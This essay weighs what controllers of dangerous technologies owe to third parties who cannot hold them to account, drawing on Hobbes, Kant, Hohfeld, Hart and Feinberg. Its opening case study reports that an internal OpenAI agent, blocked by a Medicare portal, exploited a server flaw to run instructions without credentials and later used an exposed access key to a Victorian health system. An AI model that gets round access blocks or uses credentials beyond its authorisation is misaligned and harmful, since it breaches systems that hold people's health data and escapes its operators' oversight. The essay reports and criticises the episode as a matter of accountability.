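# Safety duties of those who control powerful technologies towards people who cannot hold them to account

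## Power over people who cannot call it to account

A safety duty is an obligation to protect other people from harm, or at least to take care not to cause it. Most safety duties are owed to people who can hold the responsible party to account. Patients can sue surgeons, and citizens can vote governments out. But some people and organisations control technologies that can harm people who have no vote, contract or shares to use against them, and no practical way to sue. Operators of nuclear plants and polluting works have long had this kind of power, and the East India Company once had it over much of the Indian subcontinent. Developers of artificial intelligence are the main present-day case.

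A controller is a person or organisation that can decide whether and how to build, run, change or stop a powerful system. An affected third party is someone whose safety depends on the system but who neither controls it nor has any agreement about it with the controller. A subscriber to a chatbot has a contract with the company that runs it, but the contract covers only the chatbot, so the subscriber is still a third party with respect to an experimental system in the same company's laboratory.

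### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a program that works through a task of many steps on its own, visiting websites and running code as it goes. OpenAI had given this internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, a research question about medical spending. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline built from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November, puts the intrusion between four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time,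 which is why some accounts give 18 June and others 19 June.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and that ministers described the impact as minor. The timetable of the case is more instructive than its impact, because one can ask who could demand what from whom at each date.

In June nobody could demand anything of OpenAI, because neither the company nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. (TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives both July and mid-August as the time of discovery.) The Australian government did not learn of it for about another four weeks. *Austrálie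 zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, notes that companies alone decide whether to disclose such incidents. Few Australians were better placed to ask for an explanation than the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice of the incident.

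The notice was emailed at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that staff check that inbox once a day, and they reached the message almost 36 hours later. By 15 September the agency had confirmed the flaw, informed the country's digital intelligence service and taken the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Officials could now question OpenAI, but they could not give it orders. The agency's head of information security was worried that the company might go public first, and wrote that he would "seek agreement" that it publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. The people whom Medicare insures had no part in that conversation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*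 (2026) reported that they learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it and complained of the delay.

Even then the government relied heavily on the company for its facts. Marles first described the agents' contact with three other public bodies, including the Victorian health department, as entirely normal. According to TechRadar, OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key to a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration data and survey statistics.

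On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He conceded that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed the parties concerned much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", but beyond questioning and condemning the company in public, the committee could only make recommendations. In a letter to the prime minister on 12 October, it asked for independent experts inside the leading AI companies and for early access by security agencies to new models, as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*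 (2026).

Most of the response so far consists of plans. On 10 November the government announced a safety regulator with power to "enforce significant penalties", compulsory reporting of incidents and independent testing of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review, one of which raises the option of making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. But the published recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting rules, and they create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. The parliamentary committee's final report added 46 more recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's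 *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The government plans legislation for 2027. Federal police opened no investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, which may be right, though Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him about it.

By early December 2026 OpenAI had apologised, testified and promised to do better, and no authority in Australia had penalised it. A person insured by Medicare could demand nothing from the company at any point. Nobody has shown that such a person suffered a loss they could sue over.

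### A plant near the border

A nuclear power plant may stand a few kilometres from a national border, with a village on the other side. A regulator in the plant's own country licenses the operator and can inspect the plant and shut it down. Citizens of that country elect the government that appoints the regulator. The villagers have no part in any of this, although the fallout from a bad accident would reach them as soon as it reached the nearest town in the plant's own country.

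Unlike the Australians in the Medicare case, the villagers know exactly what endangers them. They can see its cooling towers from their homes and may have known about the danger for forty years, but nobody has to listen when they object. The Australians did not know about their problem at first, and once they did, a government with some influence took it up within days. Better disclosure would have helped the Australians a good deal but would do rather little for the villagers.

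### What accountability consists of

Accountability has a fairly exact meaning in political science. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines it as a relation in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Both sides must broadly recognise the standards as legitimate and recognise the authority of whoever judges. A show of force therefore does not count, even if politicians call it holding someone accountable. If the villagers' government threatened to cut off trade until the plant closed, it might well succeed, but it would be constraining its neighbour without holding it to account.

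By this definition the Australian committee had part of what it needed. It had a company willing to appear and a judgement that the company largely accepted, but no sanction and no agreed standard for how soon a developer must report an intrusion. Grant and Keohane treat both information and sanctions as necessary for accountability, and the committee had the facts only because OpenAI had supplied them. These two requirements can conflict. The committee's final report proposes that regulators should not penalise companies on the basis of what they must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. Giving up some sanction to get more information seems reasonable after a breach that only the company responsible had detected.

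Accountability comes after the event, whereas checks and balances require someone with different interests to cooperate before a decision can take effect. In the United States constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a means of accountability. For the nuclear plant, the regulator's approval before start-up is a check and the inquiry after an accident is accountability. Early access for Australian security agencies would be a check only if they could hold a model back because of what they found. If they could only examine the model, early access would give them information but no check.

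An inquiry into an accident with dangerous technology comes too late for the people the accident killed. Grant and Keohane allow that the prospect of a sanction can deter abuse. But it deters only controllers who expect someone to find out, and Kwon's admission about the Medicare breach suggests how weak that expectation can be.

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who has the right to judge those in power. In the participation model, the people affected by power are entitled to hold it to account, because nobody knows and cares about your interests as well as you do. In the delegation model, that right belongs to those who entrusted the power, and abuse means exceeding the authority of the office or acting against its purpose. Each model has a stricter form, in which the power-holder is expected to carry out instructions, and a looser form, in which the power-holder is expected to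 use discretion. A judge, for example, holds delegated power but must resist the wishes of those who appointed her when the law requires it.

In a democracy, the people who grant power and the people affected by it are nearly the same, so an election makes officials accountable to both. Elsewhere the two groups often differ. The World Bank and its critics can both sincerely appeal to accountability, because the Bank answers to the governments that fund and control it, while its critics want it to answer to the poor people its projects affect.

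The gap is clearest in a company. Shareholders delegate power to the managers and have little reason to object to conduct that profits the firm at the expense of outsiders. The state that charters the company can supervise it, but a state answers to its own citizens, and Grant and Keohane warn that the institutions that make a government responsive to citizens can work against foreigners. In the border plant example, voters at home may favour the site precisely because half of the danger falls on people who do not vote there. The operator can be fully accountable under the delegation model, publishing its accounts, passing each inspection and obeying its board, while the villagers have no way to hold it to account.

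The difficulty with applying the participation model to dangerous technologies is that too many people count as affected. If being affected by a decision were enough, as Grant and Keohane observe, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Counting only people whose safety is at stake narrows the group, and for a reactor one can map that group roughly from the wind and the distance. The people whom an AI agent with internet access could endanger can't be mapped this way. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents involving its agents, and no one could have listed those organisations beforehand.

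Companies face some pressure from outsiders through markets and reputation, especially if they have a famous brand. OpenAI sent a senior executive across the Pacific and said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour. Concern for its reputation was probably one reason, although fear of legislation would also explain it. Such pressure tends to favour those who already have influence. OpenAI was answering a prime minister, and it might have taken longer to send someone to answer the same complaint from a small clinic. Weak parties often depend on a stronger one to press their case, which political theorists call surrogate accountability.

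### Power, authority and the vocabulary of duties

Power, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to affect other people's lives whether or not they agree. Authority is power that someone has a right to exercise. On the delegation model, people gain authority over others only by being entrusted with it, not through wealth or superior force. On this view, the operator has authority at home when it restarts its reactor, because the public there has empowered a regulator to license it, but has only raw power over people across the border. OpenAI had no mandate from anyone in Australia to probe the portal. Some philosophers hold that living under such power is itself an injury, which they call domination, even if its holder never misuses it.

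People who make decisions without authority still have duties to others when they decide, because those duties don't depend on having the right to decide. A driver, for example, owes pedestrians care even without a mandate from them.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld worked out a vocabulary for such relations in 1913, and lawyers and philosophers still use it. Every relation in his scheme holds between two parties with regard to some act. Call the parties A and B and the act x:

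- B has a duty to A to do x if, and only if, A has a claim against B that B do x.
- B has a liberty, as against A, to do x if, and only if, B has no duty to A not to do x.

A duty and a claim are thus the same relation, seen from each party's side. A liberty is only the absence of a duty and gives its holder no protection. If the law left disclosure to the companies, then in August 2026 OpenAI was at liberty, with respect to the Australian government, to say nothing about the breach, and the government had no claim to be told. The government was also at liberty to discover the breach for itself. Albanese left unanswered the separate question of whether the intrusion itself violated a legal claim.

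Hohfeld also used the word "power", but more narrowly, for the ability to change such legal relations. Parliament has this kind of power over OpenAI's dealings in Australia. It could exercise it by passing a reporting law, which would replace the company's liberty to keep quiet with a duty to report.

In this scheme, every duty is owed to a particular party, so other people can benefit from a duty without having any claim to its performance. Suppose the plant's licence requires a second cooling system. The operator owes that duty to the regulator. The second system makes the villagers safer, but if the regulator drops the condition to save money, the villagers lose that protection and, under the licence, nobody has wronged them. The planned Australian reporting rule might well work the same way, with the government holding the claim and the people insured by Medicare only benefiting from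 the duty.

Hohfeld was describing law, but his terms apply just as well to morality, where they are needed to interpret Kwon's testimony. If OpenAI was legally free to stay silent, his statement that it should have spoken much sooner can only refer to some other kind of duty. Taking him at his word means settling to whom OpenAI owed that duty and what it required. The company could have owed it to the agency, its ministers or the people Medicare insures. The duty might have required a telephone call on the day of discovery, or enough care in June to leave nothing to report. The operator of the border plant faces the same two questions about the village. Both also face a harder question, which is what could make such a duty bind a controller when the people it protects cannot enforce it.

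## Whether there can be a duty that nobody can enforce

A sceptic would answer that nothing can make such a duty bind a controller, because no such duty exists. The argument has two premises:

1. A controller has a duty to someone only if that person is entitled to demand its performance and able to make the demand effective.
2. The people affected by an unaccountable controller cannot make any demand on it effective.

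It follows that the controller has no duty to them. The sceptic can accept that the operator of the border plant might still build a second cooling system out of decency or fear of bad publicity. But if the operator decided to save the money, the sceptic would say it had only withheld a kindness and had not wronged the villagers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is more or less true of the villagers and of the people Medicare insures. The argument therefore depends on the first premise, which combines two separate conditions, being entitled to demand something and being able to get it. A robber can get what he demands without being entitled to demand it. It is harder to settle whether someone can be entitled to demand something without being able to get it.

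### Threats and obligations

The best-known argument that a duty requires someone able to enforce it comes from the English legal theorist John Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). For Austin, one person commands another when he tells him what he wants done and is able and willing to harm him if he refuses, however politely he phrases it. Austin called the second person's liability to that harm a duty, and the harm itself a sanction. Even the smallest chance of the smallest harm is enough to create a duty. The hope of a reward does not create one, and neither does a rule that someone sets for himself, because he decides whether to carry out his own threat. Austin considered a statute that declares an act criminal but attaches no punishment to be only advice. On his view, an Australian reporting law with no penalty for failing to report would also be only advice.

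Austin's account supports the sceptic less than it first seems to. It requires that somebody be able and willing to punish, but that need not be the person whom the duty protects. He even allowed for legal duties that give nobody a matching right. On his account, a licence condition binds the operator of the border plant because the operator's own regulator can enforce it, though no villager can. The account would release only a controller whom nobody can punish, and Austin doubted that even monarchs were quite in that position, since they fear the anger of the people they govern and are subject to the law of God. He classed rules that rest on public opinion alone as "positive morality". Such rules create something that closely resembles a duty, but the public at large has no settled intention of punishing anyone. If Australian law left disclosure to the companies, OpenAI was roughly in this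 position in August 2026, since it had mainly bad press to fear if it kept quiet about the intrusion.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the view that having an obligation means being likely to suffer for disobedience. A man who hands his money to a gunman is obliged to do so, Hart pointed out, but nobody would say that he has an obligation to. Conversely, a man called up by the army still has an obligation to serve after he has fled abroad or bribed the police and no longer risks punishment. If the view were right, it would be a contradiction to say this, and it plainly isn't one. Hart's deeper objection was that a judge treats the breach of a duty as a reason for punishing the offender, which she could not do if "he had a duty" were only a forecast that she would punish him.

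A defender of Austin can fairly reply that the fugitive is still liable in the sense that the law prescribes a penalty for what he did, however likely he is to escape it. But on this view, a duty no longer requires anyone to have power over the particular offender, only that officials generally enforce the rule. A controller who evades officials would then have the same duties as everyone else the rule covers.

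The other reading, on which the actual risk of punishment matters, has the strange consequence that a company could free itself of the duty to report an intrusion like the one at Medicare by becoming good enough at hiding such intrusions.

Hart's account leaves a gap, however. He explained obligations through social rules, which exist where members of a group press one another hard to conform and regard a breach as grounds for criticism. A country with settled expectations about reactor safety has such rules, but they may not exist between two countries that have never agreed on anything about reactors, or in a world where AI agents are new. Without such rules, the villagers' claim would have to rest on moral grounds that their neighbours do not yet act on.

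### The ruler whom nobody may compel

Immanuel Kant seems to help the sceptic more. In *The Science of Right* (1797), his treatise on law and the state, he wrote that a right and the authority to compel are the same thing. A creditor's right to payment means that he may have the debtor forced to pay, not merely that he can convince the debtor that he ought to. Kant also held that the supreme power in a state "has only rights, and no (compulsory) duties towards the subject". Together, the two statements suggest that subjects have no rights against their ruler.

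Kant argued that nobody can have the right to force a ruler to obey the law. Anyone with that right would need at least as much power as the ruler and the final say on what the law requires. That person would then be the supreme power, and someone else would need the right to force him, and so on without end. There is also no third party to judge a dispute between the people and the ruler, so one side would be judging its own case. Kant concluded that subjects may never rebel, even when the ruler's abuses seem unbearable.

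The bracketed word "compulsory" limits what Kant denied. Subjects may not force the ruler to treat them rightly, but the ruler can still wrong them. Four years earlier, in *Theory and Practice*, Kant had written that the people have rights against the head of state which they cannot lose, although these are not rights to use force. He was arguing against Thomas Hobbes, who held that a sovereign cannot wrong a subject. Kant thought this was correct if a wrong means an injury that entitles the victim to use force, but he found it "quite terrifying" as a general statement.

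These rights have some content, because Kant held that a ruler may not impose on a people anything the people could not impose on itself. A war tax that fell on some landowners and spared others of the same class would be unjust, and the people could say so. Subjects may publish criticism of the government as long as they respect the constitution, but they may not resist the government. Kant called this freedom to publish the only safeguard of the people's rights.

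Kant also discussed a right that no court could enforce. In his example, a servant agrees to work for a year's wages, but the currency has lost much of its value by the time he is paid. In fairness the master should pay more, but a court would have to reject the claim because the contract contains no definite terms for the judge to apply. The example shows that Kant could think a claim well founded while denying that any judge could uphold it. It is weak support for unenforceable duties, though, since he called such rights "equivocal" and kept them apart from rights in the strict sense.

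Companies cannot claim the ruler's immunity, because Kant gave it only to the head of state. Everyone else, including a prince in his role as a property owner, is a fellow subject, and even the humblest servant must be able to have the law enforced against them. OpenAI and the plant operator are fellow subjects in their home countries. But if no common authority governs both them and the foreigners they endanger, the two sides are in what Kant called a state of nature.

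Kant wrote that where there is no common law, nobody has to respect other people's possessions without an assurance that they will respect his. But he also thought that people who cannot avoid affecting one another must leave this condition and set up a common law. He argued that they would have no such obligation unless they already had provisional rights to what they held. On this argument, people set up enforcement to secure rights they already have, whereas the sceptic thinks those rights depend on enforcement.

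### What a claim adds

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970) imagined Nowheresville, whose people are as kind as human nature allows but have no rights. They have duties, in the sense of things they must do, but they don't owe these duties to one another. Drivers stop at red lights because the law requires it and penalises those who don't, and many people feel bound in conscience to give to charity. When two cars collide, neither driver has a complaint against the other, whoever was at fault, because both owed their obedience only to the law. People can even make promises, provided they owe it to God or a ruler to keep them. Feinberg compared this to a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will readily apologise to his father but resents apologising to his brother, because that would mean accepting his brother as someone he can wrong.

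If Nowheresville is conceivable, the sceptic is wrong to think that without a claim there can only be kindness, because its inhabitants have strict duties but no claims. So even if the villagers at the border had no claim against the operator, it would not follow that the operator was free to skimp on cooling. But this would be little comfort to the villagers, because after a meltdown the operator would owe an apology to its regulator and not to them.

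According to Feinberg, Nowheresville lacks the practice of claiming. A creditor can insist on payment, complain when it doesn't arrive, or cancel the debt. The debtor has none of these choices. People without rights can still criticise each other, and this may also be a way of standing up for oneself. In practice it may work just as well as claiming, since neither stops anyone by itself. But while an engineer on another continent can criticise the way the plant is run, a villager with a claim can add that the operator owed *her* more care than this and now owes her an explanation.

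A duty to a particular person therefore seems to require that someone be entitled to demand compliance. Philosophers disagree about who that is. Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), holds that having a moral obligation means being accountable for it to other people, any of whom may demand compliance as a representative of the moral community. R. Jay Wallace (2024), in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, a draft chapter of a book on blame, gives priority to the person wronged. The wrongdoer owes her the apology, and only she can forgive. Outsiders can be indignant on her behalf, but they are pressing her claim and have to listen to her before speaking for her.

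The difference could matter in Australia. Suppose the government had accepted an apology from OpenAI in September and agreed to keep the breach quiet. If the intrusion wronged the people whom Medicare insures, then on Wallace's view they would still have had a complaint, because the government could not forgive OpenAI on their behalf. Darwall's view makes it easier to see how officials could demand an explanation without consulting those people. On both views, what matters is the authority to make the demand, which weak people can have as well as strong ones.

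The sceptic's first premise runs together two things that the word "demand" can cover:

- Someone has *standing* to complain of an act if the act wrongs her, so that she has a ground for objecting and is entitled to an answer.
- Someone has the *power to make the complaint count* if she can change the controller's conduct by complaining, or make it costly to ignore her.

Wallace gives examples of people who have standing to complain but little power to make their complaints felt. Someone with a vast fortune may be able to withdraw to a private refuge where other people's anger hardly reaches him. He escapes the effects of their complaints without answering them. Listeners may also dismiss a woman's anger as hysteria, or a Black man's as irrational. Wallace regards this dismissal as a failure to recognise people who have claims of their own. It could not be such a failure if their claims lapsed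 when nobody listened.

Having standing to complain does not guarantee that the complaint is justified. Wallace warns against deferring automatically to vulnerable people, because a complaint can fail once everyone's interests are considered. Villagers who demanded the closure of the plant might have a good claim only to better cooling and a warning siren.

### Those who cannot complain

A warder who starves his prisoners wrongs them. Suppose he also confiscates their pens, burns their letters and turns away their lawyers. If duties were owed only to people who could make their demands effective, he could end his duty to feed the prisoners by silencing them. A controller could likewise escape its duties by keeping people ignorant of what its systems had done to them. The sceptic could say that the prisoners keep the claims they had before the warder silenced them, but then people can still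 have a claim after they lose the power to press it.

Infants never had the power to claim things for themselves. A parent usually does it for them, but an infant whose only guardian is mistreating it has nobody to do so. Most people would think this makes the infant's situation worse, but few would think it cancels the guardian's duty. In a later essay, *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), Feinberg argued that a being needs interests in order to have rights, because otherwise a representative would have nothing to speak for.

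In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), Hart held that someone with a right controls another person's duty and can choose whether to insist on it or waive it. Infants and animals cannot make such choices, so he saw no use in talking of their rights, though he agreed that it is wrong to ill-treat them. The villagers are adults, so they could insist on the operator's duty or agree to relax it, perhaps in return for cheap electricity. For legal rights, Hart later counted the power to sue as part of this control, which suggests that villagers with no access to a court lack a legal right against the operator. They would still have a moral right, because they may waive the operator's moral duty without a court.

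The dispute over whether we owe duties directly to animals has little to do with whether animals could enforce them. People who deny such duties usually say that animals lack reason or moral personality, and their opponents point to animals' capacity to suffer.

People who are not yet born cannot complain now, and by the time they can, the controller may be dead. If a company buries reactor waste in leaky casks, it endangers people two centuries from now who will have no one to complain to, even though they will have good reason to. Large decisions about technology also affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. Some future people therefore could not say that a different decision would have left *them* better off, since they would never have existed. This well-known puzzle is about whether the decision harms them, and it would be just as hard if they could take legal action against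 the people who made the decision.

### Finding the party that owes the duty

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has a different objection to claims of this kind. Everyone has a duty not to commit assault, so a victim's complaint is against the person who broke that duty. O'Neill argues that a right to food is different. A hungry woman cannot say who has failed her until some institution has given someone the task of feeding her, and until then her right is more or less empty. O'Neill developed the point in *The Dark Side of Human Rights* (2005), which Besson, in *The Holders of Human Rights*, describes as a criticism of the "duty-side or supply-side" of human rights.

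A right to be safe from dangerous technology is more like the right not to be assaulted than the right to food. Both safety and food are general rights that do not say who must do what, but control of a technology often identifies the party responsible for safety. The villagers do not need an institution to tell them who has to keep the reactor cool, because the operator decides from day to day whether it runs, knows what state it is in and can shut it down. The duty may be the ordinary one that everybody has, not to injure others through carelessness, and the operator is the party best placed to break it with this reactor.

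The same is true of the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was running it. The Australians did not know this at first, but people can have a claim against a masked attacker before anyone identifies him.

Control does not always identify a single responsible party. If smoke from forty chimneys makes a town ill, perhaps no single factory made the difference. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, strangers can alter the model and run it on their own machines. The developer controlled the release but cannot switch off the copies. O'Neill's objection is strong in such cases until someone divides up the responsibility.

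A claim can be too vague to press even when it is against a known party. *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* (2013) argues, against O'Neill, that a claimable right requires more than identifying who has the duty, so her objection fits abstract rights better than it fits rights to welfare. For example, OpenAI was clearly the one that had to notify the Australians, but whether its belated email was good enough depends on how quickly, and to whom, it had to report.

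### What enforcement contributes

The sceptic is still right that unenforced duties are unreliable. Austin was wrong to think that a duty consists in the risk of a sanction, but he was right that people are more likely to obey when the sanction is more severe and more likely. A controller that faces no sanction may still do its duty, but the people who depend on it have less reason to count on that.

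Kant's subjects may not resist their ruler, so they must assume that he means them no injustice and would correct his mistakes if he knew of them. This is partly why Kant wanted them to be free to write, since a ruler who silences criticism cuts himself off from information he needs. Telling a controller about a problem can work if the controller means well. A plant manager, for example, may be glad to hear from a villager that steam is escaping from a pipe. It works less well when the controller already has most of the information, as OpenAI did, or when fixing the problem would cost it a great deal.

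A duty that nobody can enforce also tends to stay vague. Courts and regulators settle what a duty requires by applying it case by case. If nobody outside a company can do this, the company has to decide for itself how much safety it owes, and it may get this wrong in good faith. The villagers may have a sound claim to a safe reactor, but when the regulator across the border requires no more than the operator already does, they depend on the operator's judgment of what is safe.

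## Hobbes's sovereign: a duty of safety without accountability to subjects

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described a ruler who must keep people safe but does not answer to them for it. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, after years of civil war in England, and thought almost any government was better than another such war. His sovereign was the person or assembly with the final say in a state, on everything from war and taxes to what teachers may teach. Hobbes held that a sovereign cannot wrong its subjects, a claim Kant found terrifying. Yet he also gave the sovereign a long list of things to do for its subjects, and several reasons to do them. If those reasons also held for a company with a dangerous technology, the people it endangers would have less need for a way to hold it to account.

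### A covenant that leaves the sovereign out

Hobbes imagined people without a government, who live in fear of one another and agree to set one up. In Jonathan Bennett's modernised text of *Leviathan*, each tells every other that he gives up his right to govern himself to a certain man or assembly, and authorises all its actions, on condition that the other does the same. The future subjects make this covenant among themselves, so the sovereign gains power from it without promising anything.

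In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, chapter 18 of the book, Hobbes argued that the sovereign could not have been a party to the covenant. Before there is a sovereign, the crowd is not a single body that can make a contract. The future ruler might contract with each person separately, but those contracts would be void once he took power, because each subject would have authorised whatever he did, including the supposed breach. If a subject alleged a breach and the ruler denied it, there would be no judge above them both, and they would have to settle the dispute by force again.

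Hobbes used the same reasoning to argue that subjects have no grounds to complain of injury by the sovereign. Someone who acts on your authority does not injure you, so a subject who accuses the sovereign is accusing himself. This applies even to people who voted against the sovereign. In Hobbes's terms, the sovereign can commit "iniquity" but not injustice. His example in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, is King David, who in the Bible arranges the death of his soldier Uriah after sleeping with Uriah's wife. Hobbes agreed that the killing was wicked, but he held that it injured only God, because Uriah had given David the right to do what he pleased.

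The sovereign therefore owes all its duties to God rather than to its subjects, much like Feinberg's small boy, who will apologise to his father but not to the brother he kicked.

The argument relies on a very broad idea of authorisation. A patient who authorises a surgeon to operate has not authorised him to steal her watch while she is asleep. Hobbes would reply that someone has to judge where the authority ends, and that people who each judge this for themselves will end up fighting. That may be a good reason for subjects to behave as if they had authorised everything the sovereign does, but it does not show that Uriah had authorised David to kill him.

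Hobbes did allow one kind of lawsuit against the sovereign. If a subject and the sovereign disagree about a debt or a piece of land, and the sovereign bases its claim on an existing law, the subject may sue before judges whom the sovereign appoints. By relying on the law, the sovereign has shown that it wants only what the law gives it. But if it takes the land by its power alone, the subject has no case. A company's complaints procedure is similar, since the company can usually decide which complaints it will hear.

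### What the sovereign has to provide

In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that people trusted the sovereign with power for the sake of "the safety of the people". Unlike John Locke later, he did not think they could revoke this trust. He held that the law of nature obliges the sovereign to pursue the people's safety, and that the sovereign must account for its efforts to God "and to none but Him".

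Safety here includes both staying alive and "all other contentments of life" that people can earn by lawful work without endangering the state. Courts must treat rich and poor alike, so that a powerful man who injures a poor one has no better hope of escaping punishment than the poor man would have for injuring him. Hobbes thought injuries by the powerful were worse because the powerful have the least need to commit them. The sovereign may pardon offences against the state, but may not in fairness pardon an offence against a private person unless the victim agrees or receives reasonable redress. The law must support people who cannot work because of an unavoidable accident, since it would be wrong to leave them to the uncertain charity of their neighbours.

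Hobbes also advised monarchs to choose advisers who know the subject well and have least to gain from giving bad advice, and to hear them one at a time, because in a meeting envy and rivalry can lead them to contradict one another. On domestic matters, he thought the best advice comes from the complaints of the people in each province, who know best what they lack.

The sovereign provides for people's safety mainly through public instruction and through general laws that they can apply to their own cases. It has to attend to individuals only by protecting them from injuries when they complain. Hobbes compared laws to hedges, which keep travellers on the road without stopping them. He noted in chapter 21 that no state could make enough rules to cover everything people do, and that where the law is silent they may do what seems most profitable to them. This fits his broad idea of safety, which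 includes the contentments of life. If people get most of these through their own work, the sovereign can do more for them by protecting them while they work than by directing what they do. A good law is one that the people need, and the sovereign should explain why it was made, because a law whose purpose is known requires fewer words.

Public instruction also had a less attractive purpose, which was to prevent rebellion. Hobbes thought that punishment alone could not do this, because rebels regard it as an act of war and resist it when they feel strong enough. People therefore have to learn why they should obey, and learn not to envy their neighbours' form of government or dispute the sovereign's power. Hobbes also held that the sovereign has a duty to keep its essential powers, because giving them up would mean giving up the protection of its people. It must not even admit to being subject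 to its own laws (which it can repeal in any case, as he argued in chapter 26). Hobbes thus uses the ruler's duty to keep people safe as an argument against any check on the ruler.

### Why a ruler might comply

Hobbes thought the sovereign had a duty to keep its subjects safe, because the law of nature binds the sovereign as much as its poorest subject. By the law of nature he meant the rules of reason that require people to seek peace and treat others as they would wish to be treated. He held that God made this law and will judge those who break it.

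Hobbes also appealed to self-interest. In chapter 19, *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, he assumed that a ruler whose private interest conflicts with the public interest will usually follow the private one, and concluded that the best government is one in which the two coincide. He thought they coincide in a monarchy, because a king cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or too weak to fight his enemies. A corrupt member of an assembly, however, may gain more from treachery or civil war than from general prosperity.

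Subjects can also stop obeying. Their obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them, and people who lose that protection may look for it elsewhere. In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes described rebellion as the natural punishment of negligent government, just as disease is the natural punishment of intemperance. He added that rebellion is in turn punished by slaughter. He was warning rulers about what neglected people tend to do, not claiming that subjects have a right to rebel.

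These reasons work only on a ruler with enough sense to see them. In *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan*, Hoye (2024) argues that Hobbes cared about the ruler's character far more than most readers have noticed. Hoye thinks a sovereign who behaved like the selfish people in the usual accounts of Hobbes would invite civil war and perhaps his own ruin. Hobbes ended chapter 31 hoping that his book might one day fall into the hands of a sovereign who would read it without an interpreter. But subjects who depend on their ruler's character have little protection against a bad ruler.

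### How far these reasons limit the sovereign

On the traditional reading, Hobbes's sovereign is absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the main argument for this. If a government's authority has limits, somebody has to decide whether it has exceeded them. Citizens who each decide for themselves may end up fighting, and a higher authority with the last word would be the real sovereign. Kant's argument against forcing a ruler to obey the law is similar.

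In *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects*, Curran (2019) accepts that Hobbes's sovereign cannot share its power but argues that Hobbes undermined its absolutism in other ways. The duty of safety defines the sovereign's office, and subjects who lose the sovereign's protection no longer have to obey. Subjects also keep rights that they cannot give away. They may refuse to kill or injure themselves, to go without food or medicine, or to confess to a crime without a promise of pardon. Curran adds an argument from the legal scholars Larry May and David Dyzenhaus that the law of nature limits what the sovereign can make law.

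The difficulty for both readings is who decides whether protection has failed. Curran thinks the subjects must decide, since only they can be relied on to have their own interests at heart. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if each subject decides, people seem never to have left the lawless condition they set up a government to escape. Curran seems right that Hobbes left this judgement to subjects, but it also seems to fit badly with the rest of his theory, as the traditional reading holds.

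Even on Curran's reading, subjects cannot hold the sovereign to account. Most of the rights in chapter 21 are liberties in Hohfeld's sense, which free subjects from a duty to obey without obliging the sovereign to leave them alone. For example, a soldier may refuse a dangerous order if he sends a capable man in his place, but Hobbes held that the sovereign still has the right to punish refusal with death. Subjects may resist or look for another protector, but they may not judge the sovereign and punish it.

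### Companies and people who never authorised them

Hobbes would have considered a company a subordinate body, not a sovereign. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he wrote that a corporation's powers come from the sovereign and go no further than its charter and the law allow. The sovereign can fine such a body or dissolve it, and Hobbes compared dissolving it to an execution. A body with authority from a foreign power is private in the country where it acts, and lawful only if that country permits it. On this view, Australia's parliament should respond to the Medicare breach by making a law and punishing companies that break it.

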